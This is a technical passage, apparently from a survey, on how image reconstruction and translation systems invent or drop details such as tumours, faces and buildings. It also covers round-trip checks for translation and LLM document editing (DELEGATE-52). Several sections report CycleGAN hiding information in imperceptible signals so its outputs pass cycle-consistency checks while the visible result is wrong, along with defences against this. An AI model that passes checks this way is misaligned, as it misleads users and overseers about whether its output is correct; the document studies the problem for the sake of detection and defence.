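Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove that this conflict is general whenever A discards information. They measure realism by the distance between the distribution of outputs and that of genuine images. For any measure of error, the smallest achievable distance stays the same or shrinks as the permitted average error grows. A method that already achieves the smallest distance for its level of error can become more realistic only by becoming less accurate.

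For squared error, they also show that perfect realism need not cost more than a factor of two. Let X be the true object, and let X̂ be an output drawn at random from the feasible objects according to their probabilities given the data. Both have the same mean m and, once the data are fixed, are independent. The cross term therefore vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{X}-X\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat{X}-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2$$

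In the example this is 32 + 32 = 64.

There is also an exact formula for the points in between, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) credits to Freirich and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*:

$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\right)^2$$

P is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the root-mean-square distance the outputs would have to move to match the distribution of genuine examples. D* is the smallest possible squared error, and P* is the distance for the average, which achieves that error. Here D* is 32 and P* is √32. A system that outputs (7, 3) or (3, 7) at random halves the distance to √8, and the formula gives an error of 32 + 8 = 40. Reducing the distance from √8 to zero adds another 24 to the error, three times as much as the first half added.

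Blau and Michaeli looked for the same pattern in 16 methods that enlarge photographs fourfold. No method had both the lowest error and the greatest realism. The most realistic method had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate, which corresponds to the factor of two in squared error.

The output (5, 5) is still not faithful, but it visibly lacks contrast, whereas (9, 1) looks like a measurement. It is also not enough for each output to be realistic on its own. In another experiment, Blau and Michaeli removed noise from images of handwritten digits by choosing the most probable original for each one. Only one in eleven of the originals was blank, yet blanks dominated the outputs as the noise increased. Each blank output was a realistic member of the collection, even when the original had contained a digit.

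In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) apply the trade-off to invented content. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, which for a normally distributed error in one dimension is its variance. Their main result is that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Suppose the true value has variance 1 and the instrument adds independent noise of variance 1, both normally distributed. Once the reading is known, the true value still has a variance of 1/2. If the output has to vary as the true value does given that reading, the variance of the error rises to 1. They find that the trade-off is more severe in higher dimensions, as with large images. But entropy power measures how widely errors spread, not how many false lesions or buildings appear. The theorem explains why a realistic system has to guess, but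 it doesn't predict how often a guess will matter to the user.

### PULSE and the missing face

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) at Duke University designed PULSE, a system for enlarging photographs of faces, explicitly to search for a feasible image. It used StyleGAN, a network that generates photographs of imaginary people from lists of numbers. For each low-resolution photograph, PULSE adjusted those numbers until the generated face, once shrunk, matched the photograph to within a small tolerance. This took 100 steps and about five seconds.

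At the largest scale, PULSE turned 16 by 16 pixels into 1,024 by 1,024, or 4,096 output pixels for each input pixel. Different starting points led to visibly different faces that were all sharp and all shrank to the same input, but they showed people other than the one in the original image. In the documentation they published with PULSE, Menon and colleagues warn that it "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image".

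Tests of realism did not measure whether PULSE's enlarged faces matched the originals. Forty raters scored smaller images, enlarged eightfold, from 1 to 5 for realism. PULSE averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for genuine high-resolution photographs and well above the 2.92 for the next-best method. At full size, PULSE scored 2.47 on NIQE, an automatic measure of naturalness on which lower is better, while the genuine photographs scored 3.90. But when the eightfold enlargements were compared with the original faces, PULSE had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.01 decibels, worse than the 23.40 for bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement method that leaves images blurred. Menon and colleagues considered this figure irrelevant because they weren't trying to recover the original. That is reasonable for the art project they had in mind, but the figure matters to anyone using PULSE to identify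 the person in a photograph.

PULSE also uses a generator, StyleGAN, in place of the set of realistic faces. In principle, the feasible set always contains the true face, but PULSE can return only faces that StyleGAN can generate. Menon and colleagues tested it on 100 people from each of several groups. It found a matching face for 79.2 per cent of the Black people, 83.4 per cent of the White people and 90.2 per cent of the Latino or Hispanic people. They attributed the bias they had noticed less to these differences than to StyleGAN generating White faces far more often than others, and they cite an analysis that classified 72.6 per cent of its faces as White. A match therefore shows only that StyleGAN can generate some face that fits the pixels, and the faces it generates most readily depend on its training.

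### When a detail must be wrong

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) try to work out how large an invented detail could be when the true object is unavailable. Their theory covers any decoder, which is a method that turns recorded data into an image. It assumes that the noise e has a known maximum size ε and that there is a set M of realistic objects.

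Their definition of invented content is called detail transfer. Let x be the true object, δ a detail and φ the decoder, which for simplicity returns one output. The decoder transfers the detail δ to x, at size η and for a given set of noise values, if x + δ is realistic and, for every noise value e in the set,

$$\|\varphi(A(x)+e)-(x+\delta)\| \le \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\varphi(A(x)+e)-x\| \ge \eta$$

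For at least one noise value, the output must also equal x + δ exactly. The definition therefore requires the output to stay close to an object with the false detail and away from the true object. The false detail can also be a removal, so the definition covers both missing and added lesions.

Suppose the truth is (1, 9) and a decoder always returns (9, 1). The false detail is then (8, −8). The output is at distance 0 from the false object, (9, 1), and 11.3 from the true one, so the definition holds for any η up to 11.3. It does not hold for a decoder that always returns (5, 5), because that output never equals the false object.

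The necessary and sufficient conditions for detail transfer follow from the fact that x and x + δ can give the same data. If the decoder's outputs are realistic and data-consistent, and η is at most half of ‖δ‖, then detail transfer occurs if and only if the decoder reconstructs x + δ accurately when it is the true object. For the corresponding noise values, the output must always be within η of x + δ and must equal it at least once. Since x could have produced the same data, the decoder would give the same output for x, with an error of at least ‖δ‖ − η, which is no less than η. In the example, (9, 1) and (1, 9) give the same data, so the decoder that always returns (9, 1) is exactly right when the true object is (9, 1) and therefore wrong when it is (1, 9).

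Iagaru and colleagues emphasize that these conditions can be tested without knowing x. One can check how accurately the decoder reconstructs a known object, then look for a detail whose removal leaves a realistic object with nearly the same data. A positive result shows that the decoder would be wrong if the detail were absent, but not whether it is absent from the patient being scanned.

The theory also bounds the error. The worst-case kernel size is the largest distance between two realistic objects that could have produced the same data. A realistic, data-consistent output belongs to the same feasible set as the true object, so its error cannot exceed this distance, which is 11.3 in the example. The worst-case error of any decoder, whether or not its outputs are realistic, is at least half the kernel size, because no output can be closer than that to both of the objects that are farthest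 apart. In the example, the average (5, 5) reaches this lower bound of about 5.7.

Smaller errors are unavoidable for a large class of decoders. If a decoder returns one realistic, data-consistent output, at least one feasible object must lie at least half the diameter away from it. If that object is the true one, the decoder has transferred a detail. The theorem therefore guarantees detail transfer at every size η below half the diameter. It also covers decoders that return several outputs within η of one another, and realistic decoders whose outputs barely change with the noise. Adding noise to the training data to make a network more stable therefore doesn't protect against detail transfer.

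A decoder can avoid the theorem's conclusion by returning both (9, 1) and (1, 9), whose spread can serve as a warning, or by returning their unrealistic average. Iagaru and colleagues recommend reducing the ambiguity, for example by collecting better measurements. If the instrument also recorded the first pixel, only one feasible pair would remain.

An error is "unavoidable" here in the sense that the theorem proves the decoder is wrong for some possible true object. The theorem doesn't give the probability that this object occurs. If 999 pairs in 1,000 were (9, 1), always returning (9, 1) would be wrong once in 1,000 cases, yet the diameter would still be 11.3. This worst-case view may be appropriate for a rare but dangerous disease, but a hospital also needs the probabilities to estimate how many reports will contain an error.

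### Looking for alternatives

Iagaru and colleagues give two short algorithms for estimating these diameters. The first applies A to each object in a collection of genuine objects, finds those whose results match a given record to within the noise, and calculates the distance between every two of them. The second takes the largest of these distances for each record.

The estimate provably approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided that random sampling can reach every part of M. It never exceeds the true diameter, because a missing object can only make the feasible set look smaller. Half the estimated diameter is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, but the full estimate is not a valid upper bound. For example, if the collection contained only (9, 1), the estimated diameter would be zero. A search that finds no matching objects provides no information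 about the record.

A second method lets an expert test a particular detail in a particular output. It requires a linear A, such as averaging or partial frequency sampling. For example, a radiologist may want to know whether a reconstruction could have missed a cyst. They copy a cyst from another scan, keep only the part of the change that lies in the null space of A, and add it to the reconstruction. If the result still shows a realistic cyst, the data cannot rule it out. If the projection has distorted the cyst beyond recognition, the data contain evidence about it, and a data-consistent decoder could not have omitted it. This second result applies only to the cyst tested, and one of a different size or shape might still have been missed.

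### Digits, brain scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues reduced MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same network to restore them at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The closest reduced images of different originals were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise could make them indistinguishable. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits 1, 3 and 4, which were absent from its training data. With noise, its outputs contained false content, more so at 0.6 than at 0.3. This matches the theory, although noisier training may also produce a worse network for other reasons. In two clear errors at noise level 0.6, the outputs stayed at least 0.85 and 0.90 per pixel from the true digit in the affected region. The corresponding figure in a correct example was 0.37.

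The MRI experiment used more than 16,500 brain slices from the public fastMRI collection and simulated scans accelerated eightfold. The automatic search failed because even the two slices with the most similar data differed by more than Iagaru and colleagues could plausibly attribute to noise, since a U-Net reconstructed distinct details from each. They therefore turned to pasting, which let them add or remove blood vessels, or add a pineal cyst, with hardly any effect on the data. The U-Net's reconstructions did not show these changes. Much of a tumour-like mass, however, lay outside the null space, and the projection altered it considerably.

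In an example where the U-Net missed a pasted anomaly, repeating the reconstruction with different noise did not expose the error either. In the affected region, the new outputs differed from the first reconstruction by at most 0.0000133 per pixel, but from the image with the anomaly by at least 0.00125, about 94 times as much. A user who repeated the scan and got the same picture could easily conclude that the reconstruction was reliable.

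To test the bounds on many scans, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in 2,000 images. They kept 1,686 after excluding unsuitable cases, such as those in which the original and altered images gave noticeably different data. The U-Net's worst-case errors were of the same order as the lower bound but rarely reached it. Some exceeded the estimated diameter, which is unsurprising because each estimated feasible set contained only two images. The tests simulated a single receiving coil. Clinical scanners use several, and the additional data might rule out some of the pasted details.

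The satellite task was to sharpen images from Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation mission, from a resolution of 10 metres to 2.5 metres. Iagaru and colleagues had only 179 pairs of images, too few to expect two whole scenes to match, so they cut the images into more than 160,000 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels at high resolution and 4 by 4 at low resolution. The search could then find different patches that fitted the same data. Pasting showed that the low-resolution image did not determine whether certain buildings were in good condition. It did contain evidence that a group of houses existed, since trying to remove them within the null space only blurred them.

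On these patches, the errors of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, came close to the lower bound. Iagaru and colleagues take this to mean that the model predicted values near the centre of the feasible set instead of producing a sharp alternative. If so, it behaved like the system that returns (5, 5). This is good for worst-case accuracy, but such outputs may violate the theory's assumption that every output is realistic.

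### Deciding what is realistic

The bounds depend on the set M, and they exaggerate the ambiguity if M includes objects that could never occur. The satellite search, for instance, treated each patch separately, so it could return farmland in the middle of a forest, which Iagaru and colleagues consider unlikely but physically possible. Pasted anatomy raises the same problem. An expert has to decide whether a patient could have the altered ventricle or the extra vessel, and a plausible appearance is weak evidence of that.

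If M is too small, the ambiguity seems to disappear. In the noiseless digit experiment, the estimated kernel size was zero because no two stored digits had exactly the same reduced version. A larger collection, or one with continuous variation in handwriting, might contain such a pair. The MRI search also found no alternatives among 16,500 slices, although pasting produced several within the same anatomy. Failing to find an alternative is therefore not evidence that a reconstruction is right.

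The result also depends on the assumed noise level, ε, and on where in the image distance is measured. A larger ε admits more objects to the feasible set, and Iagaru and colleagues did not know what noise level was relevant for MRI. They measured distance within selected regions because an error in a small detail can disappear in an average over the whole image. Someone who knows which differences matter has to choose those regions. They also note that there is no general guarantee of detecting unrealistic outputs, so a user cannot automatically confirm that a decoder meets the theory's conditions.

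Null-space error maps use the true object, so they don't require defining M. Iagaru and colleagues replace that object with a collection of possible ones, so their method can be used when the true object is unavailable, but it depends on what the collection contains. If no scan in the collection shows a particular rare tumour, the search cannot find that tumour as an alternative, even if the patient has one.

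## Experiments in which image translators passed the checks and were wrong

In 2017, Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, and found that its reconstructed photographs contained details missing from its maps. One photograph, not used in training, showed a white roof with black dots. On the generated map, the roof was plain grey. When the reverse network turned this map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in the right places. The same happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other collections of images.

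Chu and colleagues applied adaptive histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast within each small neighbourhood of an image, and found fine variation in parts of the generated map that had looked uniformly grey. A genuine map processed in the same way lacked this variation. Hiding a message in an ordinary-looking image is called steganography, and researchers now use the word for this effect too.

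### Locating the signal with noise

To find out what kind of signal it was, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\|G(F(x)+z) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

They averaged this over 50 photographs and varied the noise's amplitude, ε, and spatial correlation, σ. The amplitude is how much the noise changes a typical pixel's brightness. A higher spatial correlation makes the noise smoother, because neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. V was close to its maximum at an amplitude of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too small a change for a viewer to notice. But once σ reached 2, the noise had little effect.

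These two results point to a faint, fine-grained signal. Suppose the hidden signal makes neighbouring pixels alternate between 127 and 129. Noise that moves each pixel separately by about three levels hides this pattern, but smooth noise might raise both pixels by three, to 130 and 132, which leaves the difference intact. The roads and parks that a person sees on a map are large, smooth shapes rather than fine-grained patterns, so most of the information about the photograph was not in the visible map. Consistent with this, saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail to reduce file size, destroyed the reconstruction.

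A user can run the same test without a reference output by adding faint noise to the output before translating it back. If the reconstruction then fails, the original round trip succeeded only because of detail that no reader of the output could use. The equivalent test for text is to reword a description before reconstructing the source from it.

### Why unequal information creates the signal

A map leaves out roof colours and the positions of individual trees, so many different photographs share the same correct map. Suppose two photographs are identical except that a roof is dotted in one and plain in the other. If F draws the correct map for both, G receives the same input twice and cannot return both photographs. The cycle loss therefore penalises the correct answer, and F can avoid this penalty only by making the two maps differ. The discriminator penalises maps that look unlike genuine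 ones, so F keeps its total penalty lowest by making the difference faint.

A map of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours consists of 196,608 numbers. If each number could go up or down by one level without anyone noticing, the map could hide 196,608 extra bits, or about 25 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

To see how the signal encodes an object, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places, one at a time, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map and translated it back into a photograph, both trees appeared. Each change extended far beyond the tree's position, but the tree still reappeared after they masked the distant part of the change. Adding one of the changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts.

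This kind of encoding requires G to amplify tiny differences, which has a further consequence. If G turns a difference of one level in the map into 50 levels in the photograph, it takes a change of only two levels to turn a dark roof into one that is 100 levels lighter. Chu and colleagues used this to make G produce any photograph they chose, x*. They started from an unrelated map and repeatedly adjusted its pixels in whichever direction brought G's output closer to x*, looking for

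$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|G(y) - x^*\|$$

The adjusted map looked identical to the starting map, but G turned it into the chosen photograph. This worked with virtually any starting map. The same method produces adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes calculated to make a network give a particular wrong answer. As CycleGAN trained, smaller changes were enough, so the training was making G more sensitive. Since G can turn a map of one town into a photograph of another, a perfect reconstruction is not evidence that the visible map is right.

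A map should leave out the dots on a roof, so the translation in the rooftop example was not wrong, but later experiments found wrong translations that passed in the same way. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) used CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving video game into label maps. In one frame, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the reverse network reconstructed the car perfectly. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) generated microscope images of cell nuclei from masks, which are drawings of where each nucleus should be. One image showed a single nucleus although its mask contained many, yet the reverse network recovered the mask almost perfectly.

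### Tumours that follow the training set

In these cases the information about the input survives in a form that no viewer can see. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a different failure in their 2018 tumour experiment, where matching the target collection changed the visible diagnosis. They trained networks to translate FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. They had 1,700 simulated slices, half of which showed tumours. They built the training sets from 1,400 slices and held back the other 300, 53 per cent of which had tumours.

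In the CycleGAN experiment, half of the FLAIR training images had tumours, while the share of T1 images with tumours varied from 0 to 100 per cent across eleven settings. A faithful translator would preserve each patient's condition at every setting. But if 80 per cent of the T1 images have tumours, a translator from FLAIR to T1 must add tumours to at least 30 of every 100 scans for its outputs to match the T1 collection. If no T1 image has a tumour, it must remove the tumours from all 50 scans that have them.

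Cohen and colleagues compared CycleGAN with two methods that use paired data. One was a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), which trains a generator against a discriminator that receives both the input and the output. The other had no discriminator and minimised only the L1 loss, the average pixel difference from the correct T1 scan. Because these two methods need pairs, the share of tumours had to change in both collections together. The researchers trained each method at every setting, 33 networks in total, and used a separate classifier to count tumours in the translations of the 300 held-out scans.

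The paper plots the resulting rates as bars without giving their values, so it supports a comparison of trends but not of exact rates:

| Method | Tumours counted in the translations | Pixel error against the true T1 scan |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Increased with the share of tumours in the target images, with the largest changes of the three | Not zero at any setting, as a perfect translation would be |
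| Conditional GAN | More stable than with CycleGAN | Varied with the share of tumours in training |
| L1 loss | Most consistent | High for tumour scans when training had included no tumours |

The network trained with the L1 loss on tumour slices alone could still translate healthy ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue, from which the network can learn. A network trained only on healthy slices has no tumour tissue to learn from. Paired data therefore help a great deal, but they do not protect against a disease that is absent from the training set. They also do not remove the influence of a discriminator, which may devote more or less of its capacity to tumours depending on how common they are.

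The classifier was only 80 per cent accurate, so it would have misjudged about 60 of the 300 scans even if every translation had been perfect. But that error would have been about the same at all eleven settings, so it cannot easily explain why the count increases with the share of tumours in the target images. The count also misses partial changes. For some scans the classifier diagnosed all 33 translations correctly, yet the tumour seemed to fade when tumours had been rare in training and to grow when they had been common.

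A round trip would not necessarily expose these errors, because a hidden signal can restore what the visible image has lost. Zhang, Pfister and Li (2019) illustrate this in *Harmonic Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* with a scan whose tumour is missing from the translation but present again in the reconstruction. They also found that balancing the collections does not prevent such errors. When they trained CycleGAN on slices of which half were healthy and half had tumours, it still removed tumours and added others elsewhere in the brain. Equal shares remove the pressure to change how many images show tumours, but they still allow the exchanges between patients that the proof of non-uniqueness relies on. A hospital can also balance only the conditions it knows about.

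Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret such translations directly without some way to verify them. They did not object to using the translations as extra training data for other models.

### Repeating the test on real scans and maps

In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the tumour experiment to a more recent collection of brain scans and newer translators. All the source images were healthy, while 60 per cent of the target images had tumours. They tested each system on 335 healthy scans, so any tumour in a translation had to be false. A tumour detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's translations. For four later GAN translators, the figure was still between 15.1 and 24.7.

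In their experiment with satellite photographs, they removed every photograph containing a highway from the source images and varied the share of maps with highways in the target images from none to about 60 per cent. Google's maps always show highways in the same orange, so pixel colour is enough to identify them without a fallible detector. As the share increased, CycleGAN and the other existing translators drew more highways that did not exist. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern with tumours.

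### Noise and a second discriminator

The most direct way to remove a hidden signal is to add noise to every output during training, before the reverse network receives it. A faint code then no longer reduces the cycle loss, so F must encode the information more robustly. Bashkirova and colleagues tested this method and a "guess" discriminator, which receives an input and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to tell which is which. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, it compares a real and a generated image of the same scene, which makes signs of hidden encoding easier to detect.

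To measure how much the reconstructions still depended on hidden information, they replaced each pixel of a generated label map with the nearest colour in the official palette. This erases any faint signal but keeps the visible labels. They then translated the cleaned map back and calculated how much the reconstruction error increased. This increase is listed in the table as the hidden-signal gap. Accuracy is averaged over label classes and measured against correct label maps that the unpaired systems had not used in training.

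| Method | Game frames: accuracy | Game frames: gap | Aerial photographs: accuracy | Aerial photographs: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 23.3% | 21.8 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 24.2% | 12.3 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 7.5 |
| UNIT | 7.5% | 6.4 | 21.2% | 19.6 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 12.6% | 2.5 | 15.3% | 21.4 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 40.4% | – | 30.1% | – |

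Both defences reduced the gap by 44 to 67 per cent, but accuracy rose by less than 1.5 percentage points and remained well below that of pix2pix. Some of the change on the game frames may be due to the smaller weight that Bashkirova and colleagues gave the cycle loss in the defended versions. The comparison between plain CycleGAN and the noise version on aerial photographs avoids this problem because both used the same loss weights.

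UNIT and MUNIT, two other translators that use a shared internal representation of both domains, had the smallest gaps on the game frames and the worst accuracy. A gap can be small because the visible labels carry the information, or because the reconstruction is poor with or without the hidden signal. Either way, a small gap does not show that the labels are correct.

The hidden signal also appeared when the two domains contained equal information. Bashkirova and colleagues translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another performing the same actions, with the same background and lighting. Adding noise during training reduced the mean squared error from 32.5 to 22.2, and the guess discriminator reduced it to 23.6. These improvements were larger than in the label tasks and suggest that a network can rely on a hidden signal even when a correct one-to-one translation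 exists.

With the guess discriminator, the network still hid some details, such as road markings. It also made a mistake that neither defence is designed to prevent. Its training data contained no truck painted white and green, and when given an image of one, it labelled the white part as building and the green part as vegetation. The reverse network could still produce a rough likeness of the truck from these labels, because the information it needed was now visible in them, even though they were wrong. Similarly, adding noise would not prevent a network from consistently swapping the labels for tree and building, because the two colours would remain easy to tell apart. Noise also does not correct for a target collection with too many tumours.

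### Filtering out fine detail

Utz and colleagues removed the hidden signal from their nuclei images with a filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. They set the finest half of these patterns to zero before passing the image to the reverse network. The discriminator still received the unfiltered image, so the filter did not force the generated nuclei to look blurred.

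Utz and colleagues used the images to train another network, StarDist, to find nuclei in real microscope pictures. They scored StarDist with F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that were right) and recall (the share of real nuclei it found). They compared the filter with two alternatives, adding noise and using a separate denoising network. The scores below are averages over three runs on a varied public collection, and a detection counts only if it overlaps the real nucleus by at least the stated amount.

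| Training images from | F1 at 50% overlap | F1 at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| With frequency filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| With denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| With added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The filter's gain at 50 per cent overlap came from precision, which rose from 74.3 to 94.0 per cent, while recall fell slightly. Training with added noise was very unstable, with a standard deviation of about 37 points, which the average does not show. On a more uniform collection, where plain CycleGAN hid less information, the filter raised F1 by only 2 points at 50 per cent overlap and 8.4 at 75 per cent.

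Despite these gains, the nuclei in the generated images deviated from those in the original masks with all four methods, most of all with added noise. The filter brought the reconstructed mask into agreement with the image. Utz and colleagues therefore discarded the original mask and trained StarDist on each image with its reconstructed mask. This is a sensible way to make training data, because it doesn't matter which nuclei an image contains as long as the labels describe them. But the method wouldn't help someone who needed an image of the nuclei in the original mask.

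With the hidden signal gone, a nucleus missing from the image was also missing from the reconstruction, so comparing the reconstruction with the input could reveal the omission. This worked only partly with the denoising network, because some nuclei missing from the image still appeared in the reconstructed mask.

### A separate place for lost information

Chu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels. F could store the roof dots there openly instead of hiding them in the picture. G would then have less need to amplify faint signals, but a successful round trip would still not show that the three visible channels were right, because the fourth could contain everything G needs.

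Wu and colleagues' StegoGAN applies a related idea to the false tumours. It first translates a genuine target image, such as a FLAIR scan with a tumour, into the source domain. A small network marks the features that seem to have no counterpart there and sends them along a separate path. Noise added to the translated image destroys any hidden copy, so the system has to use the separate path to reconstruct the tumour. In the other direction, it translates a healthy source image twice during training, once with the stored tumour features and once without them. The discriminator evaluates the first version, and users get images produced the second way. The generator can therefore give the discriminator images with tumours without adding false ones to the images people will use.

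On the healthy brain scans, StegoGAN reduced false tumour pixels to 1.1 in 10,000, about a twentieth of CycleGAN's figure. It drew no false highways at any setting. Its root-mean-square error on the brain scans fell only from 39.9 to 36.3, so the images still differed considerably from the true ones.

Every test image lacked the feature in question, so a system that erased all tumours would have scored perfectly on avoiding false tumours. The results therefore don't show whether StegoGAN would preserve a real tumour in a source scan. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that which features count as having no counterpart is subjective, and that the user has to tune how readily the system sets features aside.

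### Keeping similar tissue similar

Zhang and colleagues' HarmonicGAN adds a penalty to CycleGAN when two similar patches of an input become dissimilar in the output. If two areas of healthy tissue look alike and the network draws a tumour over one of them, the penalty increases. The penalty also applies when the network translates the output back to reconstruct the input. If the network has erased a tumour, that patch now looks like the healthy tissue around it, so restoring the tumour makes similar patches dissimilar. The penalty therefore discourages the network from inventing tumours and from hiding copies of the ones it erases.

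For translation from FLAIR to T1, the better of two versions of HarmonicGAN reduced the mean squared error from 674 to 217. In the other direction, the error fell from 1,026 to 128. Zhang and colleagues also showed a radiologist 100 real scans, each with translations by three systems in varying order, and asked how likely each translation was to lead to the same diagnosis as the real scan. HarmonicGAN averaged 4.00 out of 5, against 1.68 for CycleGAN, and the radiologist preferred its image in 95 per cent of cases. This is strong evidence of an improvement, although the ratings came from only one radiologist.

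Zhang and colleagues say that this solves the problem of added and removed tumours. However, they trained only on data with equal numbers of healthy and tumour slices, whereas Cohen and colleagues had produced the largest errors with unequal numbers. The penalty also permits any error that treats similar patches alike. If a network labels every tree as a building and every building as a tree, similar patches remain similar, so the penalty does not detect the error.

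### Diffusion and flow models

All these measurements of hidden signals and false tumours come from GANs, but many newer translators use diffusion models. In 2024, Wu and colleagues described unpaired translation with diffusion as "a nascent field with unique challenges" and left it to future work. Evidence about the two failures in diffusion translators is therefore much less direct, and has to come mainly from how they work.

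*Plasticine* (2025), which presents a diffusion system for translating medical images, summarises several designs that do not require paired images. DDIB links the two domains through the noise distributions that their diffusion processes produce. EGSDE steers a trained diffusion model with a score learned from both domains. UNSB combines diffusion with optimal transport by searching for a Schrödinger bridge, roughly the random path from one distribution to the other that minimises a cost function. As with the optimal transport methods discussed earlier, this path is the correct translation only if the cost function suits the task.

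*CycleDiff* (2025) trains a diffusion model and a translation network together, and lists better modelling of the data distribution as one advantage over GANs. This should make outputs more realistic, but it doesn't help when the target collection has the wrong share of tumours. If 80 per cent of the target images show tumours but only half the patients have them, a system that matches the collection more closely will come closer to showing tumours in 80 per cent of patients.

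Whether a diffusion translator hides information depends on its design. Without a cycle loss, training does not particularly reward it for encoding roof dots in a map. But any system that can recover the dots from the map alone must have stored them there in some form, whether it is a GAN, a diffusion model or a flow. AlignFlow, the flow-based translator described earlier, therefore cannot discard the dots, and its perfect round trips did not make its translations accurate.

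*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation with Content Preserving Perspective* (2025) notes that diffusion models can produce different outputs for the same input. Comparing these outputs provides an additional check. If three out of ten translations of a scan show a tumour, the user has reason not to rely on any one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model trained on target images that all contained tumours could add one to all ten translations.

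## Round-trip tests of documents, code, translations and captions

Someone who needs an English web page in Portuguese but can't read Portuguese can have software translate the page into Portuguese and back into English, then compare the result with the original. Survey researchers check questionnaires in a similar way, using human translators. By 2005, many users of free translation websites relied on the software version of this check, and Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether it was reliable enough to justify that.

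Somers put four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free translation systems, producing 20 pairs of scores. The forward score compared each translation with an existing human one, and the return score compared the back-translation with the original text. With BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, the correlation between forward and return scores was −0.04. With an F-score based on matching words, it was 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward score ranked fourth or fifth on the return score.

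In a second experiment, Somers tested whether a round trip could at least identify texts that suit machine translation, using three hard texts and three easy ones (the story of Goldilocks, some weather forecasts and a set of tourist phrases). The easy texts had better forward scores, but the return scores were about the same for all six. The correlations were −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score, though six texts are too few to give either figure much weight.

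Somers's explanation is that these systems translated word by word when they couldn't analyse a sentence. This often produced nonsense that the same system could easily reverse. Babelfish, one of the five, turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which means nothing in Portuguese, and then back into the original phrase. It had translated "tit" as the bird and copied "tat" unchanged, then turned the bird back into "tit" on the return.

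### Better measures of similarity

Somers acknowledged that he had compared one set of automatic scores with another and that human ratings might give a different result. BLEU in particular rewards matching words even in a garbled sentence. It also penalises good paraphrases, although even two human translators would seldom reproduce the original wording.

Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, replaced word matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Their scores correlated better with human judgements than those of the earlier entries in the WMT 2019 quality-estimation task, a shared test for methods that rate translations without a reference. The choice of system for translating back made little difference. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), in *Quality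 Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, tried a similar approach that fell short of the best existing methods, although they thought it might still suit some language pairs.

These results do not directly contradict Somers, because the similarity measure, the standard of comparison and the translation systems had all changed. Older systems often left unknown words untranslated, as Babelfish did with "tat", and neural systems probably benefit less from this. But even a better similarity measure can't detect an error that back-translation has undone. Moon and colleagues' method would have found "tit for tat" and its reconstruction identical.

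### DELEGATE-52

Documents are a harder test than sentences, because a single wrong number may matter more than all the wording around it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well large language models (LLMs) preserve documents that people ask them to edit. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and textile patterns. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), several editing tasks, and related files that the tasks do not require.

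Each task is a pair of instructions, one to transform the document and one to reverse the change. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. The two steps take place in separate sessions, so the model has no access to the original ledger when it merges the files. If an edit would normally destroy information, as reordering the sections of a report would, the first instruction also requires a small file recording the old order. The fourth channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for maps would serve the same purpose.

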